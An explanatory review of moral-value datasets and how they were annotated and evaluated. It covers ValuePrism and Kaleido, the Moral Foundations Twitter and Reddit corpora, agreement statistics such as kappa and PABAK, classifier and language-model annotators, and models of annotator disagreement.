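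### What 91% approval means

In the first rating study, three crowdworkers checked each of GPT-4's lists for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset. They answered yes or no to whether each item was good, meaning relevant, sensible and reasonable, and whether its valence was correct. All three approved 91% of the items and 87% of the valences. Of the individual answers, 97% approved the item and 95% approved the valence.

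The instructions made approval easy. Workers were to approve an item they disagreed with if somebody else could find it reasonable, and to go with their instincts when unsure. They were told not to worry if they found no bad items. They also saw GPT-4's explanation of each item, which can make a strained consideration look better than it would on its own. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 seldom wrote nonsense, but not that people use the items.

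It also does little to identify which items are bad. If each rater rejected 3% of items at random, all three would approve 91% of them (0.97³), the same as the observed rate. Kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, is consistent with this. It was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Sorensen and colleagues correctly reply that kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for labels that are rare or unevenly used, would be close to 0.9 on the same answers. Both numbers are accurate, since raters agreed on almost every item because they approved almost every item, but when one objected, the other two usually didn't. Including deliberately irrelevant tags would have shown whether the raters could identify them.

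### What people add when someone asks them

The same workers could tick a box to report a missing value, right or duty and write down what it was. They did so 0.35% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that people find it hard to think of anything GPT-4 missed.

A second study casts doubt on that reading. The researchers recruited 613 people in the United States, aiming for a diverse group, and showed them 683 items from 100 situations. Participants first said whether they personally agreed with each claim. The researchers then showed them the whole list again on a separate screen and asked whether it left out any opinion or perspective they had on the act. This time, participants said yes in 30% of cases.

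That is more than 80 times the rate in the first study. Part of the gap comes from the question, since "perspective" is broader than "value, right or duty". The researchers conclude that some perspectives don't fit their framework. Many answers were also nearly empty. Some people wrote only "Yes", and others wrote things like "do what is correct", which is a verdict rather than a consideration. So 30% is probably too high as an estimate of how often GPT-4 missed something, but 0.35% is surely too low, because leaving the box blank was the quickest way to finish the first study.

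Neither study shows what people would have listed unprompted, and most people will have trouble adding an eighth item after reading seven plausible ones. A better test would ask people what matters in a case before showing them any list, then count how many of their considerations GPT-4 had found and how many of GPT-4's nobody had mentioned.

The researchers chose GPT-4 partly because it lists more than people usually do, so the second count could be large. This breadth is useful in a tool meant to remind people of things they have overlooked, but a list that contains more than people think of is an inaccurate description of how they think about a case.

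### Whose values the raters could speak for

In the second study, participants agreed with 81% of the claims on average. All of them agreed, for instance, that preventing theft can encourage personal responsibility. Only 8% accepted a duty of gratitude as a reason to tip a landlord, and 24% accepted respect for nature as a reason not to kill a potato to save a frog. The average is lower than the approval rate in the first study, as expected, because the first study asked whether anyone could reasonably hold a view and the second asked whether the participant did.

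Sorensen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether GPT-4's lists suit some groups better than others. They compared people by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and ran 32 tests. Two gave *p*-values below 0.05: men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely to. One or two such results would be expected by chance in 32 tests, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers accurately say that they didn't reject the hypothesis of no difference.

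These results don't show that the groups are alike. That would require choosing in advance a difference too small to matter and ruling out anything larger, and several groups were too small for this. The demographic tables cover only 468 of the participants, including 34 Hispanic people, eight Native Americans and seven Jews. Hispanic participants agreed with 77% of the claims and white participants with 81%. Going by the published standard errors, the true Hispanic rate could be anywhere from 19 points below the white rate to 12 points above it. Those errors seem to treat each person as giving a single answer, when each gave about fifty, so the real range may be narrower. The 35 bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, against 29% for straight participants. This difference may be due to chance, but it gives little reason to assume the groups are alike.

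A bigger problem is that the tests compared average agreement, which can hide opposite disagreements that cancel out. Liberals accepted 83% of the claims and conservatives 80%, but they differed sharply on some of them. On helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, presumably someone escaping slavery, 16 of 17 liberals accepted a duty to protect life, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. On giving people things for free, 8 of 9 conservatives agreed that personal responsibility counted against it, compared with 4 of 16 liberals. The researchers chose these as the most extreme cases among hundreds, so chance must account for some of the contrast.

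All the participants lived in the United States, which the researchers list as a limitation. The study could easily have missed concerns that are common in other countries but absent from GPT-4's lists.

### When raters preferred Kaleido to GPT-4

The third study compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations that Kaleido hadn't trained on. Two raters saw each pair of lists, without explanations or valences, and said which was more accurate, which was more complete and which they preferred overall. A win rate of 50% would mean that raters saw no difference.

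| System | Items per list | Preferred overall | More complete | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido 3B | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Kaleido 11B | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Kaleido 3B, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| Kaleido 3B, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| Kaleido 3B, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 39.5% | 49.0% | 39.8% |

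A model that learned only from GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-4. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that training on so many examples made it a specialist, and that its relevance scores filter out poor candidates. But the overall advantage is small. With 400 judgments per system, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the 3B model's 55.5% is barely distinguishable from a tie, and the 11B model's 58.3% can't be distinguished from the 3B model's score.

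Length explains part of the result. GPT-4's lists had seven items on average, and the same 3B model went from losing to winning when the researchers let it produce more. Longer lists should seem more complete, but they also scored higher on accuracy, even though the instructions defined accuracy by the share of errors and irrelevant items. Removing the relevance filter, which ought to let errors in, raised the accuracy score from 58.9% to 64.3%. The raters seem to have rewarded length when they were meant to judge correctness, and they barely agreed with each other on accuracy, with a kappa of 0.05. The researchers cite earlier findings that people prefer longer outputs.

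Length can't fully explain the results, because GPT-3.5 wrote more items than GPT-4 and still lost, as did the smallest Kaleido. Raters can evidently tell a poor list from a good one, but it is less clear whether they can tell two good lists apart.

### Whose idea of relevance Kaleido learned

The researchers compared Kaleido most directly with human judgment on relevance. They took about 700 items from GPT-4's lists for 100 unseen situations and collected 18 judgments of each. They compared the share of people who called an item relevant with Kaleido's relevance score, which is the probability the model gives to the answer "relevant". The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five model sizes, so the scores account for between 6% and 10% of the variation in how many people called an item relevant (the squared correlations).

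These figures probably understate how well Kaleido separates relevant considerations from irrelevant ones. GPT-4 had listed every item in the test, and people called nearly all of them relevant, so there was little variation to predict. The correlation would presumably have been higher if the test had included some clearly irrelevant items. The result does show that Kaleido only weakly predicts which plausible considerations people find most relevant.

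Models that learned GPT-4's lists better did not match people's judgments better. The 11-billion-parameter model was the best at telling GPT-4's items from the borrowed ones, with 89% accuracy, yet its scores had the lowest correlation with people's judgments. The 60-million-parameter model was 66% accurate, but its scores correlated slightly better with those judgments. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest model's scores are too confident. They say they would like to train on human relevance judgments, which would address the problem more directly.

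A relevance score of 0.95 for honesty in the white lie case means the model assigns a high probability to honesty belonging on the list. The score doesn't measure how much honesty matters in that case, though it is easy to misread as a weight.

Kaleido did much better on valence and explanation. Raters accepted 92.0% of the 3B model's valences and 92.6% of its explanations, compared with 93.1% and 94.7% for GPT-4. They also agreed with each other more about valence (kappa 0.35) than about relevance (kappa 0.07). People may find it easier to judge whether a consideration supports or opposes an action than to judge whether it is relevant.

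### Two probes: false balance and human rights

A system built to find considerations on both sides might invent some where there are none. To check for this false balance, Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten plainly good acts and ten plainly bad ones. Kaleido produced nothing in favour of the bad acts and nothing against the good ones. They rightly call this limited evidence, because even if the 20 acts were a random sample of clear cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

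The descriptions also made the test easy. "Lying to someone just to hurt them" and "Breaking a promise without a good reason" explicitly exclude any justification for the act. Acts that are clearly wrong but described neutrally would have been harder. One example, "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away", is among ten randomly chosen outputs that the researchers publish. Kaleido's output lists compassion in favour of it, with the explanation that the high five shows empathy for someone who has lost a pet.

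For the second probe, the researchers extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and looked for each in ValuePrism. They used a language model to find the 20 closest candidates for each right, then decided by hand whether any matched. They found a match for all but one, which they report as 97.5%. The exception was protection against arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home and correspondence. The search missed at least a partial match here, because "Right to privacy" appears in the dataset, for example in the entry on declaring your full income to the tax agency. The researchers were more generous elsewhere, counting "The right to freedom" as a match for the entitlement to a social and international order in which everyone's rights can be realised.

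This shows that GPT-4 names a wide range of rights. But a right counts as covered if it appears once anywhere among 49,000 entries, so we can't infer from the figure whether GPT-4 lists the right to a fair trial when a fair trial is at stake.

### What later work has changed

The dataset has not changed, and its documentation says the researchers don't plan to update it. The documentation also says that nobody should use the dataset for real decisions or advice. Sorensen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, repeats the original rating results unchanged.

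The dissertation names two limitations: most of the values are phrases of only a few words, and many of the situations are moral dilemmas. Short phrases can be ambiguous. "Respect" can mean deferring to a parent or leaving a stranger alone, so two people who both approve the tag may have different things in mind. Sorensen responds with value profiles, which are longer descriptions of what a particular person cares about and shift the focus from the situation to the person judging it. Other researchers have used Kaleido to extract values from Reddit comments about real conflicts, which is closer to the original aim.

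While trying to group people by their profiles, Sorensen remarks that ValuePrism's roughly 4,000 distinct values "resist categorization". Moral foundations theory, by contrast, assumes that a handful of categories will cover most of what people care about.

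## How social media posts are labelled with moral foundations

Trained people label social media posts by hand using a fixed list of moral foundations, whereas GPT-4 wrote whatever considerations seemed to fit a situation for ValuePrism. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) contains 35,108 tweets labelled by hand in this way, and *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 Reddit comments. Both teams worked mainly at the University of Southern California, and they had three members in common.

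Both teams wanted to measure moral language so that social scientists could study how it relates to behaviour such as protest and charitable giving, not to teach machines right from wrong.

| | Twitter corpus | Reddit corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 35,108 tweets | 16,123 comments |
| Topics | All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo | Twelve subreddits in three groups: US politics, French politics, everyday life |
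| Moral labels | Ten: a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations | Seven: six foundations and thin morality |
| Annotators | 13 students | Five students, chosen from 27 |
| Annotators per post | At least three | At least three |

### Finding posts with moral content

Most posts contain no moral language, even on divisive topics, so annotators would have found little to tag in a random sample. Both teams therefore used word embeddings to choose posts. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers averaged the embeddings of some seed words for each foundation to get a vector *f*, and averaged the embeddings of the words in a post to get a vector *p*. They scored the post by the cosine of the angle between *p* and *f*, *p*·*f* / (|*p*||*f*|), which is close to 1 when the post's vocabulary resembles the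 seed words and close to 0 when it is unrelated.

For each Twitter topic, Hoover and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten labels and added 500 with scores near zero, so only about a tenth of the tweets came from the low-scoring group. Trager and colleagues took half their comments from the top 5% of scores and half from the rest, and required each comment to have at least ten words or word pieces. For the US and everyday subreddits, they kept only comments with a vote score of at least ten, so unpopular opinions are probably rare in that part of the corpus.

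This sampling makes the corpora useful for training, but it means the share of posts with a given tag doesn't measure how often people express that concern online. The sampling also favours moral language that resembles the seed words, and experts differ over which words belong to which foundation. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compared three published dictionaries of moral words. Fewer than half the words in the first appear in the second, and about 90% of the words in the third appear in neither of the others. The second dictionary assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care.

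### One tweet through the coding manual

Annotators for the Reddit corpus followed a revised version of the Twitter manual. They first decided whether a post expressed a concern from any of the six foundations, and marked all that applied. If none applied, they considered the label "thin morality", which means a moral judgment that refers to no particular foundation. If that didn't apply either, they marked the post as non-moral. Finally, they recorded how confident they were.

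One tweet reminds anyone who chooses to become a police officer that they have "a responsibility to uphold justice and treat everyone equal", followed by the hashtag #AllLivesMatter. The equality foundation clearly applies. Proportionality, the concern that people get what they deserve, is less clear, because "justice" could mean deserved punishment, but the writer doesn't say what anyone deserves. Authority is the hardest to decide. The manual gives "duty" as a sample word for it, and the tweet is about a police officer's duties, but the writer wants officers to treat people equally and isn't asking anyone to defer to the police.

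An annotator who finds a foundation in the tweet can't also choose thin morality. Trager and colleagues label the tweet with equality alone, and an annotator who still wonders about authority would choose "somewhat confident". The hashtag may help with interpretation, but it can't justify a label by itself. The manual's example of this is a tweet about having fries with a drink, tagged #Equality.

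Labelling some posts requires more guesswork about what the writer meant. Hoover and colleagues imagine someone posting that everything going on with abortion is "reprehensible". A secular liberal might mean that women are losing their rights, a fairness concern, while a conservative Christian might mean that abortion is a desecration, a purity concern. Hoover and colleagues trained annotators to rely mainly on what a text states and to infer the writer's intention only when they had strong grounds. A literal reading can also mislead, since someone who threatens to murder a dog because it is too cute isn't expressing a wish to harm it.

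The annotators saw each Reddit comment without the post it answered, because many of the posts are long. On a forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, a reply may make little sense without that description.

The manuals also differ on lying. The Twitter manual lists "honesty" and "dishonest" among the words that suggest fairness and its violation, so an annotator might tag "You lied to her" as cheating. The Reddit manual's sample words for equality and proportionality include neither, so loyalty or thin morality is a more likely choice there.

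Neither corpus records which foundation matters most in a post. In earlier work, Hoover and colleagues asked coders to separate the main concern from secondary ones. The coders agreed reasonably well on whether a concern was present but much less on which was dominant, so the researchers recommend tagging only presence.

### Who annotated, and how many had to agree

All 13 Twitter annotators were undergraduate research assistants. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side, one in the middle and two on the conservative side. On a moral foundations questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. The Reddit annotators were also liberal-leaning undergraduates, from families with higher incomes than the average American's.

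Both teams discussed disagreements early in training and sometimes changed labels after these discussions. They then asked annotators to be consistent but not to override their own judgment just to agree. Hoover and colleagues argue that training annotators until they rarely disagree would hide real uncertainty about which foundation a post expresses.

The Reddit team trained 27 students for two months and chose five to do most of the annotation, partly for their commitment and partly because their labels were the most reliable. This is a sensible way to get consistent data, but it probably raised the measured agreement above what five students picked at random from the 27 would have reached. The agreement figures are therefore weaker evidence that people in general can apply the categories consistently.

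The researchers combined the annotators' answers by what they call a majority vote, although half the votes are enough. A post read by three or four people gets a foundation's tag if at least two of them mark it. Four people read most of the election tweets, and more than half of all the moral tags on that topic come from tied votes. About two in five Reddit comments also had four annotators. If two marked care and the other two marked thin morality, the comment would get both labels, a combination that no single annotator was allowed to choose.

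The labels depend heavily on how many annotators must agree. Nguyen and colleagues combined both corpora with a set of news articles and counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it. Under this rule, 9.8% of the Reddit comments are labelled with purity, compared with about 2% when half the annotators have to agree. The stricter rule therefore removes the label from roughly four in five of the comments that at least one annotator marked for purity.

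### What kappa and PABAK measure

How much annotators appear to agree on purity depends on how agreement is calculated. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 comments and each label 20 as purity, but only six comments get that label from both.

| | Second annotator: purity | Second annotator: not purity |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: purity | 6 | 14 |
| First annotator: not purity | 14 | 966 |

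They gave the same answer on 972 comments, so their raw agreement *p*ₒ is 97.2%. But two people who each marked 20 comments at random would also agree most of the time, because they would both leave most comments unmarked. Their expected agreement *p*ₑ is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.972 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.29

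PABAK replaces the expected agreement with 50%, as if both answers were equally common. The formula then reduces to 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale and gives 0.94. The two random annotators would have a kappa of 0 but a PABAK of 0.92, so a high PABAK for a rare label is weak evidence that annotators recognise the same thing.

When a label is rare, a few posts can change kappa a great deal. If the annotators had agreed on the purity label for ten comments instead of six, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.49.

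Both teams had more than two annotators and used Fleiss's kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of annotators. The next table gives the results for the 5,358 election tweets, with the range of kappa across six topics. The range excludes the seventh topic, Hurricane Sandy, because its published figures are identical to those for the whole corpus, so one set must be wrong.

| Label | Election tweets with the tag | Kappa | PABAK | Kappa across six topics |
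|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 398 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Harm | 588 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.39 |
| Fairness | 560 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Cheating | 620 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Loyalty | 207 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 128 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Authority | 169 | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.10 to 0.54 |
| Subversion | 165 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.53 |
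| Purity | 409 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Degradation | 138 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.07 to 0.28 |

Betrayal has the lowest kappa in the election tweets but is tied for the highest PABAK, because annotators seldom marked it and often marked different tweets when they did. Fairness and cheating have the highest kappas. In most topics, annotators agree less about the loyalty, authority and purity labels than about the care and fairness ones. Large exceptions include the Black Lives Matter tweets, where kappa reaches 0.64 for loyalty and 0.54 for authority. Kappa for the two purity labels does not exceed 0.28 on any topic.

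Hoover and colleagues conclude from PABAK that agreement is reasonably high. This is true in the sense that two annotators will often give the same answer about a random tweet, which helps in estimating how many labels in the dataset are doubtful. Kappa is more useful for deciding whether people apply a category consistently, because it shows whether they pick out the same posts. The Twitter evidence for this consistency is fairly weak for most foundations. Trager and colleagues also calculated both statistics and prefer PABAK because moral posts are rare.

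Low agreement isn't always due to a label being rare. In the All Lives Matter tweets, annotators barely agreed beyond chance on whether a tweet had any moral content. About 39% of these tweets carry the non-moral label, yet kappa for that label is 0.02 and PABAK is 0.16, which corresponds to raw agreement of 58%.

Still, the Twitter annotators had higher kappas on most labels than the people who rated the quality of ValuePrism's tags. Their task was also harder, because they had to find the concern in the text themselves instead of approving one a model had suggested.

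### Moral judgments that fit no foundation

The thin morality label applies to 2,414 comments in the Reddit corpus, or 15% of the total, which is more than any of the six foundations. The manual's examples of it include "John is a good man" and "What he did was absolutely wrong."

This result is surprising because the theory's categories are meant to cover most moral concerns, and especially since the sampling favoured comments with vocabulary close to the foundations' seed words. A random sample of moral comments might have contained even more thin morality.

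The simplest explanation is that many commenters give a verdict without a reason. Someone who writes "You were wrong" may well be thinking of harm or loyalty but not mention it. The reason may also be obvious from the original post, which the annotators didn't see. If this explains most of the 2,414 comments, the label reflects the limits of short texts more than gaps in the theory.

The manual defines thin morality as a judgment that doesn't *clearly* refer to a foundation, so the label mixes comments that give no reason with comments that may give a reason the theory doesn't cover. For example, "He's a liar" names a specific fault, and "She had no right to decide that for him" appeals to personal freedom, but liberty is not among the six foundations in the Reddit corpus.

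Researchers could separate the two by showing annotators the original posts. If annotators then assigned a comment to a foundation, its earlier thin label would be attributed to missing context. The remaining comments could be sorted by whether they gave any reason. Without such a study, 2,414 is best read as an upper limit on how many comments received the thin label because the list of foundations was incomplete. It doesn't include comments that annotators put in a poorly fitting category, as may have happened with dishonesty.

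A comment tagged as thin morality gives a model little more to learn from than a norm label would. It is less informative than an entry in the Norm Bank, because the tag doesn't record whether the writer was praising or condemning someone.

### What happens when fairness becomes two categories

The Reddit corpus has six foundations because Atari and colleagues (2023), drawing on questionnaire research, replaced fairness with equality and proportionality. Equality is concern for equal treatment and outcomes, as in a complaint about racial discrimination. Proportionality is concern that rewards match effort or merit, as in a complaint about a lazy colleague's promotion.

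If the two new categories simply divided up the old one, researchers could merge them to compare the corpora. Trager and colleagues' own examples show that this doesn't work. They relabelled several tweets from the older corpus:

| Tweet | Old labels | New label |
|---|---|---|
| "All Lives Matter" is an excuse to ignore oppression and inequality | Harm, cheating | Inequality |
| Protesters chant "No justice, no peace" after Freddie Gray's death | Non-moral | Proportionality |
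| The police union president denies that officers did anything wrong | Cheating | Proportionality |
| A customer refuses to pay a phone company, calling its charge fraud | Cheating | Disproportionality |

The first tweet lost its harm tag, although splitting the fairness category gave no reason to remove it. The second gained a moral label, so proportionality includes cases that the earlier annotators had not counted as fairness. Some of these changes may reflect different annotators rather than different definitions, but merging the new categories would not undo them in either case.

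The new definitions also leave it unclear which foundation covers impartial procedure. Trager and colleagues describe proportionality as fairness in procedure in their introduction, but define it by merit in the manual. A biased trial of a guilty person is unfair even if the sentence is what that person deserves. An annotator could label a post about such a trial as equality because the court treated the defendant worse than others, but the manual doesn't make clear which label applies.

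Nguyen and colleagues merged equality and proportionality back into fairness. They also counted thin morality, the label for moral judgments that fit none of the categories, as the absence of any foundation. This gave them three datasets in a common format, but it discarded the distinction between equality and proportionality and the evidence of moral judgments outside the categories.

### How well classifiers learn the tags

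Trager and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the tags from the text. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's tags that match the annotators') and recall (the share of the annotators' tags that the model predicts). They also trained BERT on the Twitter corpus, reduced to a similar size, and tested each model on the other corpus.

| Category | Trained and tested on Reddit | Trained and tested on Twitter | Trained on Reddit, tested on Twitter | Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit |
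|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | Equality 0.58, proportionality 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Thin morality | 0.39 | – | – | – |

On Reddit, the model is much better at detecting moral content of any kind, with an F1 of 0.76, than at identifying which kind it is. Its accuracy also varies by subject. F1 for care is 0.72 in everyday discussions but 0.43 in French politics, where F1 for proportionality falls to 0.16.

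These scores should be compared with how well human annotators agree. In the invented purity example, the two annotators each marked 20 comments but had only six in common, so scoring one against the other would give an F1 of 0.30. BERT's 0.51 for purity is therefore not obviously poor. The comparison is imperfect because BERT is scored against labels that combine several people's votes, which should be more stable than any one person's answers.

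Performance falls for every foundation when a model trained on one corpus is tested on the other. The losses are large. On tweets, F1 for care drops from 0.75 to 0.53 when the training data come from Reddit, although the definition of care hardly changed. Differences in topic, length, period and annotators probably contribute. Trager and colleagues call the cross-corpus results encouraging because the models still recover part of the pattern in unfamiliar text.

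Fairness is affected the most, and the changed definition seems to be part of the reason. To test the Reddit model on tweets, the researchers counted either equality or proportionality as fairness. Most of the tweets it tagged were ones the Twitter annotators had also labelled as fairness (precision 0.76), but it missed more than three quarters of the tweets they had labelled (recall 0.23). This would be expected if the old category included many complaints that the two new ones don't.

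### Language models as annotators

In a later version of the paper, Trager and colleagues tested whether two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral, could tag comments when given only instructions or a few examples, without being trained on the corpus. The best F1 scores were about 0.43 for care and about 0.20 for purity (calculated from the published precision and recall). Training Llama on the corpus raised these to roughly 0.53 and 0.31, still below the scores of BERT, a much smaller model.

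They also tried models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. These models' F1 scores, averaged over the six foundations, ranged from 0.22 to 0.35, compared with 0.49 for BERT. Size alone didn't help much, since with the manual's definitions in the prompt, Llama scored 0.26 with 70 billion parameters and 0.23 with 8 billion. The highest score among the larger models came from GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model that generates reasoning before its answer. All of these are small or medium-sized open models, so the results can't show how the strongest systems would perform.

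Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They estimated the correct labels with a statistical model that allows for disagreement among annotators, instead of treating the majority label as the truth. They report that the language models typically ranked among the top quarter of human annotators and missed fewer moral concerns than people did.

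Better models are one likely reason for the difference, but the choice of measure also matters. Skorski and Landowska used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases tagged and the share of other cases correctly left untagged. A model that applies a label too often can score well on this measure but poorly on F1. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments express purity, and a model tags 16 of them along with 80 that don't. It has found 80% of the true cases and correctly left 92% of the others untagged, so its balanced accuracy is 86%. But only 16 of its 96 tags are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.28.

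Which result matters more depends on how the tags will be used. Generous tagging suits a researcher who wants to find every comment that might be about purity and will check them by hand. If someone trained another model on the unchecked tags, most of its purity examples would be false. Neither study shows that the foundations are the right categories, since a model can learn to copy annotators whatever list they use. Trager and colleagues also state in their documentation that success on the corpus is not a test of moral reasoning.

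### Adding the demand and the people involved

A foundation tag shows which moral concern a writer appeals to, but not what the writer wants done about it. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tried to record both in *The Moralization Corpus*. They define a moralization as an argument that uses moral values to justify a demand or position, and they studied moralizations in German texts such as parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to newspapers.

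Annotators mark three things in each moralization: the value, the demand, and the people or institutions involved. They label values using the original five foundations plus liberty. If the demand is only implied, they write it out themselves, so a complaint that women earn less than men becomes a demand that women be paid equally. For the people and institutions, they mark who makes the demand, who is supposed to act, who would benefit and who would lose.

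Becker and colleagues give the example of someone who calls for a cap on refugees to keep Germans safe. The value is safety, the demand is the cap, and the beneficiaries are Germans. Someone else might demand that the country admit more refugees to protect them from war. With foundation tags alone, both texts could get the same care label, although the writers want opposite policies and are concerned about different people. Labelling the demand and the beneficiaries distinguishes the two texts. The demand also provides some of the information about valence that ValuePrism records and foundation tags lack.

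The corpus has 11,503 passages, each containing at least one word from a dictionary of moral terms. Most mention a value without arguing from it, as when a researcher reports collecting data on child poverty. The passages that do argue from a value, called moralizations, contain 1.6 values on average. Harm was the most common value at 22%, while authority and subversion together made up about 5%. Almost half the demands were implicit, so a system that looked only for explicit calls to action would miss many of them.

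Two annotators with a background in linguistics first decided independently whether each passage was a moralization, with a kappa of 0.71. This is far above the Twitter figures, but the task was simpler, with one yes-or-no question and a checklist. Becker and colleagues have no comparable figure for the values, demands and roles, because one person marked these and another reviewed them. Having two people annotate everything separately would have taken too long.

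Some labels were wrong despite the good kappa. Three experts rechecked the test passages labelled neutral and found 278 more moralizations. Largely because of this recheck, moralizations make up 45% of the test set but only 18% of the rest of the corpus, which the experts haven't yet rechecked.

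## Why annotators disagree about moral foundations

The Twitter and Reddit annotators agreed only modestly on most foundations. Whether this counts against the foundations depends on why they disagreed. In an invented example, one annotator tags the comment "You lied to her face" with loyalty and another marks it as thin morality. The second annotator may have skimmed the comment. The text may be ambiguous, since "her" could be a close friend or a stranger. The category may be unclear, since the Reddit manual doesn't place lying under any foundation. Or the first annotator may care more about loyalty and notice it sooner.

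| Cause | Pattern in the labels | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Slips on easy and hard posts alike, and different answers when the same person labels a post again | More time and attention |
| Ambiguous text | Disagreement concentrated on particular posts, with low confidence | More context |
| Unclear category | Disagreement concentrated on particular foundations, whatever the post | A better definition |
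| Moral outlook | Stable differences between people that match their answers to other moral questions | Nothing in the manual |

An annotator may consistently label differently from others because they hold different values or because they interpret the manual differently. For example, someone who decides that lies belong under loyalty will tag them that way every time, even if they value loyalty no more than anyone else. Stable differences are therefore evidence against carelessness, but telling these two explanations apart requires a measure of the annotator's values that doesn't come from the labels.

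Alvarez Nogales and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, studied which tweets in the Twitter corpus are hard to annotate and found that those with strong moral meaning are harder. If most disagreement came from faint hints of morality, these tweets should be easier. Perhaps a strongly moral tweet touches on several foundations, giving annotators more to disagree about.

The order of the foundations by annotator agreement is different for images than for tweets. *MoralCLIP* (2025), which trained a model to connect images and text by their moral content, had 12 people tag four batches of 50 images, with three people per batch. Agreement was 0.42 for care, 0.40 for purity, 0.22 for authority and 0.18 for fairness, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for annotators who labelled different items. On Twitter, fairness is among the foundations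 people agree on most and purity among those they agree on least. The image sample is small, and alpha for purity varied a lot between batches. Still, an unclear category should cause trouble in any medium, so the reversal suggests that low agreement on purity in tweets comes partly from the tweets. Disgusting things may be easier to recognise in a picture than in a short text.

### A layer for each annotator

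In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested whether disagreement in the Twitter corpus is predictable. They kept every annotator's labels instead of merging them, which gave about 128,000 annotations for each foundation. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was low to moderate for every foundation, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

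Each foundation has its own model, trained to predict whether a given annotator would mark a tweet with the virtue, the vice or neither ("absent"). BERT turns the tweet into a list of 768 numbers, *h*, and a shared layer converts these into three scores, *ℓ* = *Wh* + *b*, one for each answer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With no further layer, the model makes the same prediction for every annotator.

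The simpler version of the annotator layer adds three biases *B*ⱼ for each annotator *j*, one per label, to the shared scores *ℓ*, so that *ℓ′* = *ℓ* + *B*ⱼ. Suppose the shared scores for care, harm and absent are 1, 0 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%. An annotator whose biases are +1, 0 and −0.5 gets scores of 2, 0 and 1.5, and the probability of care rises to 57%. These biases are the same for every tweet, so they capture only how readily an annotator uses each label.

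The larger version compresses *h* into 256 features, *z*, and gives each annotator a separate set of weights, so that *ℓ′* = *W*ⱼ*z* + *b*ⱼ. The model can then capture differences in how annotators react to particular content. For example, one annotator might treat criticism of the police, but not of a parent, as subversion, while another does the reverse.

Ren and colleagues tested the models on unseen tweets, using labels from annotators whose other labels were in the training data. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

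| Foundation | No annotator layer | Biases only | Separate weights | Gain from separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

When annotators disagree about a tweet, a model that predicts the same label for all of them must get at least one wrong. Telling the model who made each label would help very little if the disagreement came from random slips, so the gain of about ten points is good evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic. The gain doesn't entirely rule out carelessness, since an annotator who hurries and leaves most tweets untagged is also predictable.

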